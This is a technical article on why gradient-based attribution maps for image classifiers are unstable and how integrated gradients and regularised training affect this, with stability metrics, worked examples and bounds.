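# Integrated gradients and regularised training as remedies for unstable feature attributions

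## What feature attributions are and how their stability is measured

A feature attribution is a list of scores that measure how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. In an image the parts are usually pixels, and the scores are drawn over the picture as a heatmap, called an attribution map or saliency map. People use these maps to check what a neural network based a prediction on. But a change to the image too small to see can rearrange the map while the prediction stays the same. Researchers have tried to fix this in two ways. Integrated gradients changes how the map is computed, by averaging gradients over a path of images from a reference image to the input. Regularised training changes the network instead, either by penalising unstable attributions or by making the network a smoother function.

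*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who uses a classifier to read a tissue image. The classifier labels the image malignant, and the doctor uses the region highlighted on the attribution map to decide where to take a biopsy. A second image could look identical and get the same label, but have a map that highlights a different region. The doctor would have no sign from the label that anything was wrong, and might take the biopsy from the wrong place.

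### The plain gradient

A classifier takes an input $x$ and computes a score, or logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score, denoted $S(x)$. The simplest attribution is the plain gradient, which gives feature $i$ the value $\partial S/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the score changes as that feature increases and the others stay fixed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, three per pixel. Many researchers take the absolute values, and Ghorbani and colleagues also divide them by their total so that they sum to one.

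If the score is a weighted sum of the features, its gradient is the list of weights. This is the same at every input, so perturbing the input doesn't change it. The gradient can therefore be unstable only if the network is non-linear.

### Why the map can move when the score does not

In many image networks the non-linearity comes from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. As *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) explains, a network of such units divides the space of inputs into flat-sided regions. The scores are linear inside each region, so the gradient is constant there, but it can jump at a border.

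Gradient attributions can be unstable even with only two features. The score $S = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ equals the larger of the two features. At the input (1.00, 0.99), the score is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1.00), the score is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each feature by 0.01 leaves the score the same but shifts the whole attribution from the first feature to the second.

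The same instability occurs in large networks. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) searched for the small change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that most altered the gradient map. The network gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 on the original and 0.7307 on the altered copy. People could hardly tell the two images apart, but their gradient maps looked very different.

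Input curvature measures how fast the gradient turns as the input moves. For a smooth function one reads it off the Hessian $H$, the table of second derivatives. A small step $\delta$ has two effects:

$$S(x+\delta) - S(x) \approx \nabla S \cdot \delta, \qquad \nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta.$$

The change in the score depends on the gradient, but the change in the map depends on the curvature, so a step at right angles to the gradient can turn the gradient a long way while leaving the score unchanged to a first approximation. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) explain this geometrically in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. All inputs with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface curves tightly, a small step along it sharply changes the gradient's direction.

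A ReLU has no curvature except at its kink, where the curvature is infinite. This makes it awkward to analyse, so researchers often substitute softplus, which replaces the kink with a smooth bend. A parameter $\beta$ controls how sharp the bend is, and the second derivative of softplus never exceeds $\beta/4$. When $\beta$ is large, softplus closely approximates a ReLU.

Ghorbani and colleagues use a single unit, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, to show why high dimension makes attributions even less stable. The unit's gradient is $g'(w \cdot x)\,w$, and a step $\delta$ changes every entry by the relative amount $(w \cdot \delta)\,g''/g'$. Suppose the weights are all the same size and $w$ has length one. If each of 150,528 values shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the shifts add up and $w \cdot \delta$ is about $388\,\epsilon$. If the signs are random, the shifts mostly cancel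 and $w \cdot \delta$ is typically about $\epsilon$. However, a single unit can only scale its map up or down. The order of the features changes only when several units with different weights contribute to the score, as in the two-feature example.

### The networks, and adversarial training

Most experiments on attribution stability use one of two kinds of image network. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the picture, so each early unit depends on a small neighbourhood, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into patches, represents each as a vector, and mixes the vectors by attention, a weighted averaging in which any patch can draw on any other. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, point out that the standard gradient methods were developed alongside CNNs, so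 results from one kind of network may not carry over to the other. Many transformers also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, which removes the kinks but not the curvature.

Adversarial training is a way to make predictions resist small changes. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the training examples. Adversarial training first looks for the perturbation of each example that raises the loss most, within a limit $\epsilon$ per pixel, and then lowers the loss on that:

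$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big].$$

This objective does not include the attribution map. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) stress in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* that a network's prediction can stay steady over a neighbourhood while its gradient varies irregularly there. One therefore has to test whether adversarial training also stabilises the maps.

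### Noise, attacks and altered models

Maps change for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

Random noise is the mildest case because it isn't chosen to do harm. Ghorbani and colleagues shifted every pixel of 512 ImageNet photographs up or down at random by 8 on the 0–255 scale. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's activations with those on a reference input. They also found that the overall shape of the maps barely changed, which means much of the turnover was between neighbouring pixels of similar rank. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) reports that small amounts of Gaussian noise lowered a CNN's accuracy only mildly but substantially reduced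 the correlation between the maps from before and after the noise was added.

In an attribution attack, an attacker perturbs the input to change the attribution map without changing the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues built early attacks of this kind, and Dombrowski and colleagues could make the map match a picture they chose.

In the third case, the input is unchanged, but someone who controls the weights can retrain the network so that its outputs on realistic data stay the same while its maps show whatever that person likes. The 2020 paper by Dombrowski and colleagues uses credit scoring to illustrate manipulation of both the model and the input. A supplier could alter the model to hide that it relies on race or sex. A customer, who controls only the input, could perturb it so that a fair decision appears to rest on a forbidden feature. Smoothing the network helps against the customer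 but offers little protection against a supplier who can replace the network.

### The measures

To put a number on instability, one computes the map $e$ at the input $x$ and the map $e'$ at a nearby input $x'$, and compares them. The common measures are these:

- **Top-k intersection** is the share of the $k$ highest-scored features that are still in the top $k$ afterwards.
- **Spearman's rank correlation** compares the two orderings of all $n$ features. Without ties it equals $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the number of places feature $i$ moved.
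- **Kendall's rank correlation** takes all pairs of features and subtracts the share that switched order from the share that kept it. For both rank correlations, 1 means an identical order and −1 a complete reversal.
- **The angle between maps** treats each map as an arrow in $n$ dimensions. Researchers usually report its cosine.
- **Max-sensitivity** is the largest distance $\|e - e'\|$ over all inputs within a radius $r$ of $x$. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it and estimate it by random sampling.
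- **Relative input stability** (RIS) divides the relative change in the map by the relative change in the input and takes the largest ratio found.
- **Relative output stability** (ROS) has the same numerator but divides by the change in the logits.

*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced RIS and ROS. Both metrics use only perturbations that keep the predicted class. Although the S stands for "stability", a higher value means a less stable map.

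Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had earlier estimated a local Lipschitz constant by dividing the distance between maps by the distance between inputs. This ratio has no upper limit for the gradient of a ReLU network. In the two-feature example, the gradient jumps by $\sqrt{2}$ across the border however short the step is, so the ratio is 100 for the step described there and 1,000 for one a tenth as long, while max-sensitivity is $\sqrt{2}$ in both cases.

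A small example shows how far the measures can disagree. Let an input have five features, all equal to 1, with the map (10, 8, 3, 2, 1). Three nearby inputs shift every feature by 0.01 up or down:

- **Reversed tail:** the map becomes (10, 8, 1, 2, 3) and the logits move by 0.1.
- **Swap:** the map becomes (10, 3, 8, 2, 1) and the logits move by 0.02.
- **Doubling:** the map becomes (20, 16, 6, 4, 2) and the logits move by 0.2.

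Reversing the tail moves two features two places each, so Spearman's correlation is $1 - 6 \cdot 8/120 = 0.6$. Three of the ten pairs switch order, so Kendall's correlation is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The swap moves two features one place each, which gives 0.9 for Spearman's and 0.8 for Kendall's. The distance from the original map is $\sqrt{2^2+2^2}$ for the reversed tail, $\sqrt{5^2+5^2}$ for the swap, and $\sqrt{178}$, the length of the original map, for the doubling.

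Two different formulas are called RIS. Agarwal and colleagues calculate the percentage change for each feature separately, then combine these changes. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) instead divides the length of the whole change by the length of the whole map.

| Measure | Reversed tail | Swap | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 intersection (higher is steadier) | 100% | 50% | 100% |
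| Spearman (higher is steadier) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Kendall (higher is steadier) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Angle (lower is steadier) | 12° | 31° | 0° |
| Distance (lower is steadier) | 2.8 | 7.1 | 13.3 |
| RIS, Agarwal and colleagues (lower is steadier) | 94 | 80 | 100 |
| RIS, Myana and colleagues (lower is steadier) | 21 | 53 | 100 |
| ROS (lower is steadier) | 21 | 89 | 11 |

The swap is more stable than the reversed tail by rank correlation, but less stable by top-2 intersection, angle and distance. The two versions of RIS also order these two cases differently. The reversed tail does badly on the feature-by-feature version because its least important feature went from 1 to 3, a change of 200%. The doubling is perfectly stable by order and angle, least stable by distance, and most stable by ROS, simply because the logits moved more. Max-sensitivity over these three inputs would be 13.3, which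 comes entirely from the doubling, the one case in which no feature changed rank.

The right stability measure depends on how the attribution map is used. A doctor who looks at the brightest region needs the highest-ranked features to stay the same, so a swap that changes them is dangerous, while doubling every value is harmless. A rank correlation over 150,528 values mostly reflects the order of the many unimportant ones.

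Published results contain the same conflict. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compared attribution maps for 2,430 chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning three CNNs, so the change came from retraining, not from the input. With the LayerCAM method, the overlap of the highlighted regions was 0.777 for InceptionV3, 0.699 for DenseNet201 and 0.519 for ResNet50V2. The correlation between the maps was in the opposite order, at 0.220, 0.368 and 0.403 respectively. The paper mainly examines how the choice of attribution method changes the ranking of the models, but here the ranking also depends on the choice of measure.

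### Scale, and the limits of sampling

Distance-based measures depend on the size of the scores. Multiplying every attribution by 1,000 raises max-sensitivity a thousandfold, though the heatmap looks the same once the software has rescaled its colours. A method can therefore look stable just because its scores are small, and so can a network whose training has shrunk its gradients. In tests by Myana and colleagues on the CNN ResNet101, max-sensitivity was 0.139 for SmoothGrad, which averages the plain gradient over noisy copies of the input, and 0.687 for integrated gradients. By that measure, SmoothGrad is about five times as steady. But their RIS, which corrects for the size of the scores, was 102 for SmoothGrad and 30 for integrated gradients, which makes integrated gradients the steadier method.

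ROS depends instead on how much the output changes, which is its denominator. Training that flattens the outputs shrinks this denominator, so ROS gets worse even if the maps change exactly as much as before. A change in ROS after retraining is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which part of the ratio changed.

Max-sensitivity, RIS and ROS are defined as worst cases, but in practice researchers estimate them from samples. The largest change among 50 random perturbations cannot exceed the largest change among all possible ones, so the estimate is only a lower bound on the true worst case, and an upper bound requires a proof. The lower bound can be loose, because the directions that change an attribution map most are rare in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Myana and colleagues got the 0.687 above from 50 random perturbations of each of 100 images. When they searched for these directions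 by gradient ascent within the same radius, the figure for integrated gradients rose to 2.04, about three times as high. That figure is still a lower bound, since the search ran from only three starting points per image and maximised the angle between the maps, not the distance.

### Stability is not faithfulness

A perfectly stable attribution can be useless. A program that ignores the network and draws the same bright disc in the middle of every image gets a perfect score for stability, because its map never changes. Yeh and colleagues show formally that a constant attribution minimises max-sensitivity. A milder, real example is attention rollout, which multiplies together a transformer's attention tables to trace where information flowed. Nishankar and colleagues found its maps consistently stable but poor at locating the object. Its formula does not contain the class score, so for a given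 image it produces the same map for every class.

The disc lacks faithfulness, meaning that its scores do not reflect what the model uses. Yeh and colleagues measure this lack as infidelity. They perturb the input substantially, use the map to predict how much the output should change, and average the squared errors of those predictions.

Stability and faithfulness can improve together. When Yeh and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to the plain gradient on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, max-sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. They attribute this to modest smoothing, but enough averaging would remove the differences between inputs.

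A small user study in the same paper suggests that smoothing alone does not make a map informative. Yeh and colleagues trained one network to rely on a picture of a bird or frog and another to rely on a caption beside it. Sixteen people then tried to tell from the maps whether a network was using the picture or the caption. They were right 47% of the time with the plain gradient, 50% with SmoothGrad, 53% with integrated gradients and 88% with a map built to minimise infidelity. Guessing would give 50%, and each figure rests on only 32 answers, so the first three are indistinguishable. The fourth is much higher, although that map had an advantage because its perturbations removed exactly the left or right half of the image, the same halves people had to choose between.

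Researchers also disagree about how stable a map should be. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the plain gradient correctly measures local sensitivity at both the original and the perturbed input. The sensitivity itself changed, so the network is what is fragile. Agarwal and colleagues similarly argue that a map should change when the model's behaviour does, for example when the network reaches the same label through different internal units. They therefore compared changes in the map with changes inside the model and in its output. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) warns that the usual measures assume a smooth model and can mislead when the model is not smooth.

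Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how stable an attribution map should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a network needs to see everything that influences the output, including unstable reactions to background noise, which a smoothed map would hide. But to learn about a disease from the network's prediction, a user needs the features that matter consistently across similar images, and they suggest the map may then have to be steadier than the model.

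## What the mathematics of integrated gradients implies about stability

Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient over many inputs instead of taking it at one. The user first chooses a baseline $x'$, a reference input that should contain no information, such as a black image. IG then follows a straight line from the baseline to the input $x$, averages the gradient along it, and multiplies each feature's average by the distance that feature moved. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of feature $i$ as

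$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Here $f$ is the output to explain, usually the score of one class, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered. If black pixels have the value zero, the path consists of increasingly bright copies of the photograph.

In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ equally spaced points:

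$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

With a zero baseline and a single step, this is the gradient at the input multiplied by the input, an older attribution called gradient times input. It is the natural comparison for IG because the two differ only in the averaging.

### What the axioms require

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced the averaging to deal with saturation, not instability. Their example is $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient gives no credit to the function's only feature. The Unofficial Google Data Science post *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* shows the same effect in a large image network. The network labelled a photograph of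 a fireboat correctly with a probability of 0.99996, but gradient times input added up to only 0.000046 over the whole picture. The probability had risen while the image was still dark and levelled off once $\alpha$ passed 0.2.

The 2017 paper starts from axioms, properties that any attribution ought to have. Three matter most:

- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
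- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently their insides work.
- **Completeness:** the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

IG satisfies completeness because the gradient multiplied by the direction of the path is the rate at which the output changes, and adding up that rate along the path gives the total change in output from baseline to input. Sensitivity follows because, when only one feature differs from its baseline value, every other feature scores zero and that feature receives the whole change in output. Implementation invariance holds because the formula uses only the function's gradients.

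None of these axioms requires stability, because each concerns the map at a single input rather than how maps at neighbouring inputs compare. Completeness comes closest, because it makes the total of the scores change by exactly as much as the output does. An attacker who keeps the output fixed therefore can't change the total, but can still move all of it from one feature to another.

The paper's remaining axioms don't help with stability either. They cover features the model ignores, weighted sums of models, and features with interchangeable roles. Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that only methods that integrate gradients along a path, as IG does, satisfy the main axioms. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that this is false as stated. The claim relied on a cost-sharing theorem, which assumes that cost never falls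 as demand rises, but a network's output can fall as a feature increases. They repaired the claim by adding an axiom, again a condition on one input at a time, that no score may be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input.

### A ripple that averaging removes

Averaging can still make maps more stable, and it does so when the gradient fluctuates along the path. Take

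$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 0.01\sin(200x_1).$$

The sine term changes the output by at most 0.01, but its slope is steep, so the gradient in $x_1$, $1 + 2\cos(200x_1)$, ranges from −1 to 3. If $x_1$ goes from 1.005 to 1.021, half a period of the sine, the output rises by 0.016 while the gradient falls from 3 to −1. Gradient times input is no more stable, falling from 3.02 to −1.02.

With a zero baseline, IG gives

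$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = x_1\int_0^1 \big(1 + 2\cos(200\alpha x_1)\big)\,d\alpha = x_1 + 0.01\sin(200x_1).$$

Over the same half wave, the IG attribution for $x_1$ goes from 1.005 to 1.021. The path from zero crosses 32 full waves, and their rising and falling parts cancel. The plain gradient can change at a rate of up to 400 per unit of $x_1$, while IG changes at a rate of at most 3.

The example is favourable because the ripple depends on a single feature. When a function is a sum of separate functions of each feature, IG gives each feature exactly its own contribution to the change in output, so a feature's score changes only if its contribution does. Networks combine features non-additively, so credit can shift from one feature to another.

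### A kink that averaging leaves alone

For $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline, IG is as unstable as the plain gradient. Every point on the path is a scaled-down copy of the input, so the same feature is the larger one all the way. At the input (1.01, 1.00), the gradient is therefore (1, 0) throughout and IG is (1.01, 0). At (1.00, 1.01), IG is (0, 1.01). The attribution moves entirely from the first feature to the second, even though the output is 1.01 and completeness holds at both inputs.

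This happens because the border between the two regions, the line $x_1 = x_2$, runs through the baseline. Two straight paths that leave the baseline on opposite sides of the border stay on those sides. The gradient is constant along each path, so averaging does not change it.

Lundstrom and colleagues use the function $\max(y_2 - y_1, y_1 - y_2)$ to prove that IG need not be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that no constant limits how much the attributions change per unit of change in the input. They compare the inputs $(1, 1+\epsilon/2)$ and $(1, 1-\epsilon/2)$. The first feature's score is −1 at the first input and 1 at the second, a gap of 2 however small $\epsilon$ is. The output is $\epsilon/2$ at both inputs, so the two features' scores nearly cancel at each, but their signs swap from one input to the other.

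Other methods that satisfy the same axioms can be stable here. Sundararajan and colleagues mention one, the Shapley–Shubik method, which switches features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time and averages the resulting changes over every possible order. For the maximum, it gives (0.51, 0.50) at the first input and (0.50, 0.51) at the second. Its drawback is the amount of computation, since $n$ features have $n!$ orders. The axioms therefore neither guarantee stability nor rule it out, since they are satisfied both by integrated gradients, whose attributions flip on this function, and by Shapley–Shubik, whose attributions barely change.

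Moving the baseline off the border also makes IG stable here. With the baseline at (0.5, 0), the scores are (0.51, 0) for the input (1.01, 1.00) and (0.49, 0.02) for (1.00, 1.01). The path to the second input now crosses the border, but not until 98% of the way along, so the map changes only slightly. As the input moves, such a crossing point slides along the path, and credit shifts gradually from one feature to the other.

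Averaging gradients along the path can even add instability. An example is the maximum capped at 0.5, $f = \min(\max(x_1, x_2), 0.5)$. Near (1, 1) the output is constant, so the plain gradient and gradient times input are both zero, which is stable but uninformative. IG from zero is (0.5, 0) at (1.01, 1.00) and (0, 0.5) at (1.00, 1.01). These attributions sum to the output, but they switch from one feature to the other because IG includes gradients from the early part of the path, before the output reaches the cap.

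### Networks without bias terms

The trouble with the maximum extends to a whole class of networks. A bias term is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies every internal value by $\alpha$ as well, because weighted sums, ReLUs and the usual pooling operations all scale in proportion. Hence $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ gives

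$$\alpha\,\nabla f(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\nabla f(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla f(\alpha x) = \nabla f(x).$$

The gradient is therefore the same at every point between zero and the input. With a zero baseline, its average equals the gradient at the input, so $\mathrm{IG}_i = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ exactly. The averaging has no smoothing effect, and IG is as unstable as gradient times input.

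Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved this identity and put it to a different use. They wanted IG to be cheap enough to compute at every step of training, and in a network without biases one gradient does the work of about 128. They trained three image networks on ImageNet with and without bias terms:

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Without biases | Gap between IG and gradient times input, with biases | Without biases |
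|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.2% | 78.5% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.4% | 90.3% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.6% | 91.1% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The gap is the mean relative difference between the two maps. Without biases, the only remaining gap is the error of the numerical sum. With biases, the two maps are far apart, so the averaging changes the result in ordinary networks. Biases shift the borders between linear regions away from zero, so the path crosses them, as it did for the maximum with the baseline (0.5, 0).

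*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) cites theoretical and experimental work in which IG behaves like gradient times input on deep ReLU networks. The large differences in value that Hesse and colleagues report between the two methods count against this as a general rule. But two maps can differ greatly in value and still rank the pixels similarly, so someone who looks only at the brightest region might notice little difference.

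The identity holds for logits but not for probabilities, because the softmax function that turns logits into probabilities does not scale in proportion to its input. It also makes the heatmaps of bias-free networks stable when the whole input is dimmed, since dimming multiplies all scores by the same factor and leaves the pattern unchanged. In an example by Hesse and colleagues, the maps of a bias-free AlexNet kept their pattern when the contrast fell to 30%, while those of the ordinary AlexNet changed visibly. This does not guarantee stability against an attacker, who can change the image in other ways.

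### Why the curvature term halves

If the model has no kinks, one can limit how far IG moves. Add a small perturbation $\delta$ to the input. The baseline stays where it is, so the path pivots around it, and a point at fraction $t$ of the path moves by only $t\delta$. The change in the score then splits into two parts:

$$\Delta \mathrm{IG}_i = \delta_i\int_0^1 \partial_i f\big(\gamma(t) + t\delta\big)\,dt \;+\; (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \Big[\partial_i f\big(\gamma(t)+t\delta\big) - \partial_i f\big(\gamma(t)\big)\Big]dt,$$

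where $\gamma(t) = x' + t(x - x')$ is the original path and $\partial_i f$ is the derivative in feature $i$. The first part arises because the feature now travels a slightly different distance. The second arises because the gradients along the path have changed.

Suppose $\partial_i f$ never exceeds $M$ in size, and the gradient never changes by more than $L$ times the distance moved. $L$ is then an upper limit on the input curvature. The first part is at most $M\|\delta\|$. In the second, the bracket is at most $Lt\|\delta\|$, and the average of $t$ from 0 to 1 is one half. This gives

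$$|\Delta \mathrm{IG}_i| \le \Big(M + \tfrac{1}{2}L\,|x_i - x'_i|\Big)\|\delta\|.$$

For the gradient at the input multiplied by the same difference $x_i - x'_i$, the whole perturbation applies and the half disappears:

$$|\Delta \mathrm{GI}_i| \le \Big(M + L\,|x_i - x'_i|\Big)\|\delta\|.$$

Lundstrom and colleagues prove the bound for IG using the feature's full range instead of $|x_i - x'_i|$. Myana and colleagues get the same factor of one half in a bound for a modified version of IG. The factor also appears in the derivative of the sum that programs compute. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) differentiates that sum and finds that the second derivatives at step $k$ are weighted by $k/m$. These weights average $(m+1)/(2m)$, which is 1 for a single step and 0.51 for 50 steps.

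The maximum function can illustrate how much difference the half makes. It equals $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and replacing ReLU with softplus, a rounded version with sharpness $\beta$, makes it smooth. The table gives the change in the first feature's score between (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01), with a zero baseline. The bounds use $M = 1$ and $L = \beta/2$.

| Sharpness $\beta$ | Change in gradient times input | Its bound | Change in IG | Its bound |
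|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.086 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.469 | 0.728 | 0.246 | 0.371 |
| 1,000 | 1.010 | 7.2 | 0.871 | 3.6 |
| ReLU | 1.010 | none | 1.010 | none |

IG moves about half as far as long as the bend is gentle compared with the size of the step. At $\beta = 1{,}000$ the bend is so narrow that both inputs lie well outside it, and IG loses most of its advantage. By then the bounds are larger than the scores, so they rule nothing out.

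Halving the bound doesn't always make the heatmap steadier, even for smooth functions. For $f = x_1x_2$ and a zero baseline, gradient times input gives $x_1x_2$ to each feature and IG gives $x_1x_2/2$. IG changes half as much because its scores are half as large, and the two heatmaps are identical after rescaling. Hesse and colleagues show that IG is gradient times input divided by $k$ for any function that scales as a fixed power $k$ of the input, so the two heatmaps also match after rescaling for these functions.

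$L$ also measures curvature only near the input in the bound for gradient times input, but along the entire path in the bound for IG. A flat region around the input therefore does not guarantee stable IG attributions if the curvature is high elsewhere on the path. The capped maximum is an extreme case of this.

### The single-layer bound and ReLU

Bhusal and colleagues derive bounds for the simplest possible network, a single unit $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$ with a smooth activation function $H$. For the plain gradient they get

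$$\|\Delta \mathrm{VG}\| \le \sup|H''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|\delta\|,$$

and for IG with baseline $x'$

$$\|\Delta \mathrm{IG}\| \le \Big(\sup|H'|\,\|w\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sup|H''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x - x'\|\Big)\|\delta\|,$$

where $\sup$ stands for the largest value a function can take. They conclude that curvature and the size of the weights govern both methods, and they use this to motivate training that makes the network smoother.

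The two bounds don't show that IG is more stable than the plain gradient. IG's bound has an extra term and grows with the distance to the baseline, a dependence Bhusal and colleagues call benign. For a mid-grey image of 150,528 values between 0 and 1, a black baseline is 194 units away, so the curvature term in IG's bound is 97 times the one in the plain gradient's.

Most of that factor comes from one loose inequality. The derivation multiplies each weight by $x_i - x'_i$ and then bounds the length of the resulting vector by $\|x - x'\|\,\|w\|$. If pixels lie between 0 and 1, multiplying by these differences cannot make any weight larger, so $\|w\|$ alone is a valid bound. With this tighter bound, the curvature term for IG is half the plain gradient's, whatever the number of pixels. For a softplus unit with $\|w\| = 1$, the bounds become $(\beta/4)\|\delta\|$ for the plain gradient and $(1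 + \beta/8)\|\delta\|$ for IG, so IG's is smaller when $\beta$ exceeds 8.

A single unit is also a poor model of the instability seen in practice, because curvature can only scale its IG map and plain gradient up or down, not reorder the features.

None of these bounds limits how much a ReLU network's attributions can change, because they require finite curvature and the curvature is infinite at a kink. One therefore can't infer stability from the formula, although some maps from ReLU networks are stable, as IG for the maximum was from the baseline (0.5, 0). Bhusal and colleagues ran most of their experiments on residual networks, which normally use ReLUs, so their bound can suggest what to try but doesn't guarantee anything about the results. Even when a deep network is smooth, the constants corresponding to $M$ and $L$ are generally intractable to compute, as Myana and colleagues note.

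### Dependence on the baseline

An IG map also changes with the baseline, even if the input and the network stay the same. For the maximum at (1.01, 1.00), the baseline (0.5, 0) gives the scores (0.51, 0), while (0, 0.5) gives (0.02, 0.49), so the baseline determines which feature gets most of the credit. An off-centre baseline made the scores steadier earlier, but the baseline (0.5, 0) gives the first feature nearly all the credit even at (1.00, 1.01), where the second feature is larger.

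Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested this with two networks. They trained the first on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate, which kept the weights, predictions and gradients the same. The plain gradient maps were identical. The IG maps differed with a zero baseline, because zero is black in one encoding and white in the other. The IG maps agreed when the baseline was the lowest pixel value in the data, which is black in both encodings.

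The black baseline failed too once the shift had a pattern. Kindermans and colleagues added a faint drawing of a cat to every image, changing each pixel by at most 0.3, and again adjusted the biases to keep the predictions the same. The cat then appeared in the IG map of a digit with either baseline. This doesn't violate implementation invariance, because the two networks are built for different inputs and so compute different functions.

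Shifting the baseline along with the data undoes the effect, because it leaves both $x - x'$ and the gradients along the path unchanged. The experiment therefore reveals a problem with the rule for choosing the baseline more than with the integral. It also differs from an attribution attack, in which the network and its encoding stay fixed. In practice, two teams that prepare the same images differently risk getting different maps from equivalent networks, with no change in the predictions to alert them.

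Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that scores near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal. The second condition matters because a slightly perturbed photograph of a microscope can score zero for "elephant" but would leave traces in the attribution map if used as the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues accept both a black image and an image of pure noise, but prefer black partly because it tends to give cleaner maps. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that with a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero because it equals its baseline value, even if it belongs to a blackbird. Some modified versions of IG average over several baselines to avoid this problem. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution depends on such choices and that anyone who reports a heatmap should state them.

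### Dependence on the number of steps

The sum that approximates the integral can bring back instability that exact averaging would remove. For the function with the ripple, 32 steps to $x_1 = 1.005$ match the 32 waves on the path, so every sampled gradient is at its maximum of 3, and the sum gives a score of 3.02 instead of the exact 1.005. At $x_1 = 1.021$, half a wave further, the steps no longer line up with the waves and the sum gives 0.96. The computed score falls by two thirds while the exact score rises slightly. With 64 steps, the computed scores at the two points are 1.005 and 0.99.

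How many steps a real network needs depends on how rough it is. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 were usually enough to get within 5% of the integral, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system, which they describe as highly non-linear. More recent work has found a wide range:

- *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which applies IG to the internal feature maps of image classifiers, got almost the same ranking from 20 steps as from 300.
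- *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps on language models. Falcon, Llama and Mistral settled at around 500, while Qwen converged more slowly and got 1,000.
- *XU-RS* (2026), also on language models, used 512 points for 123 of its 128 baselines and 2,048 for the other five.
- *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting models of the Earth system, accounted for 99.42% of a shift in predicted temperature with 4 steps and 99.99% with 64.

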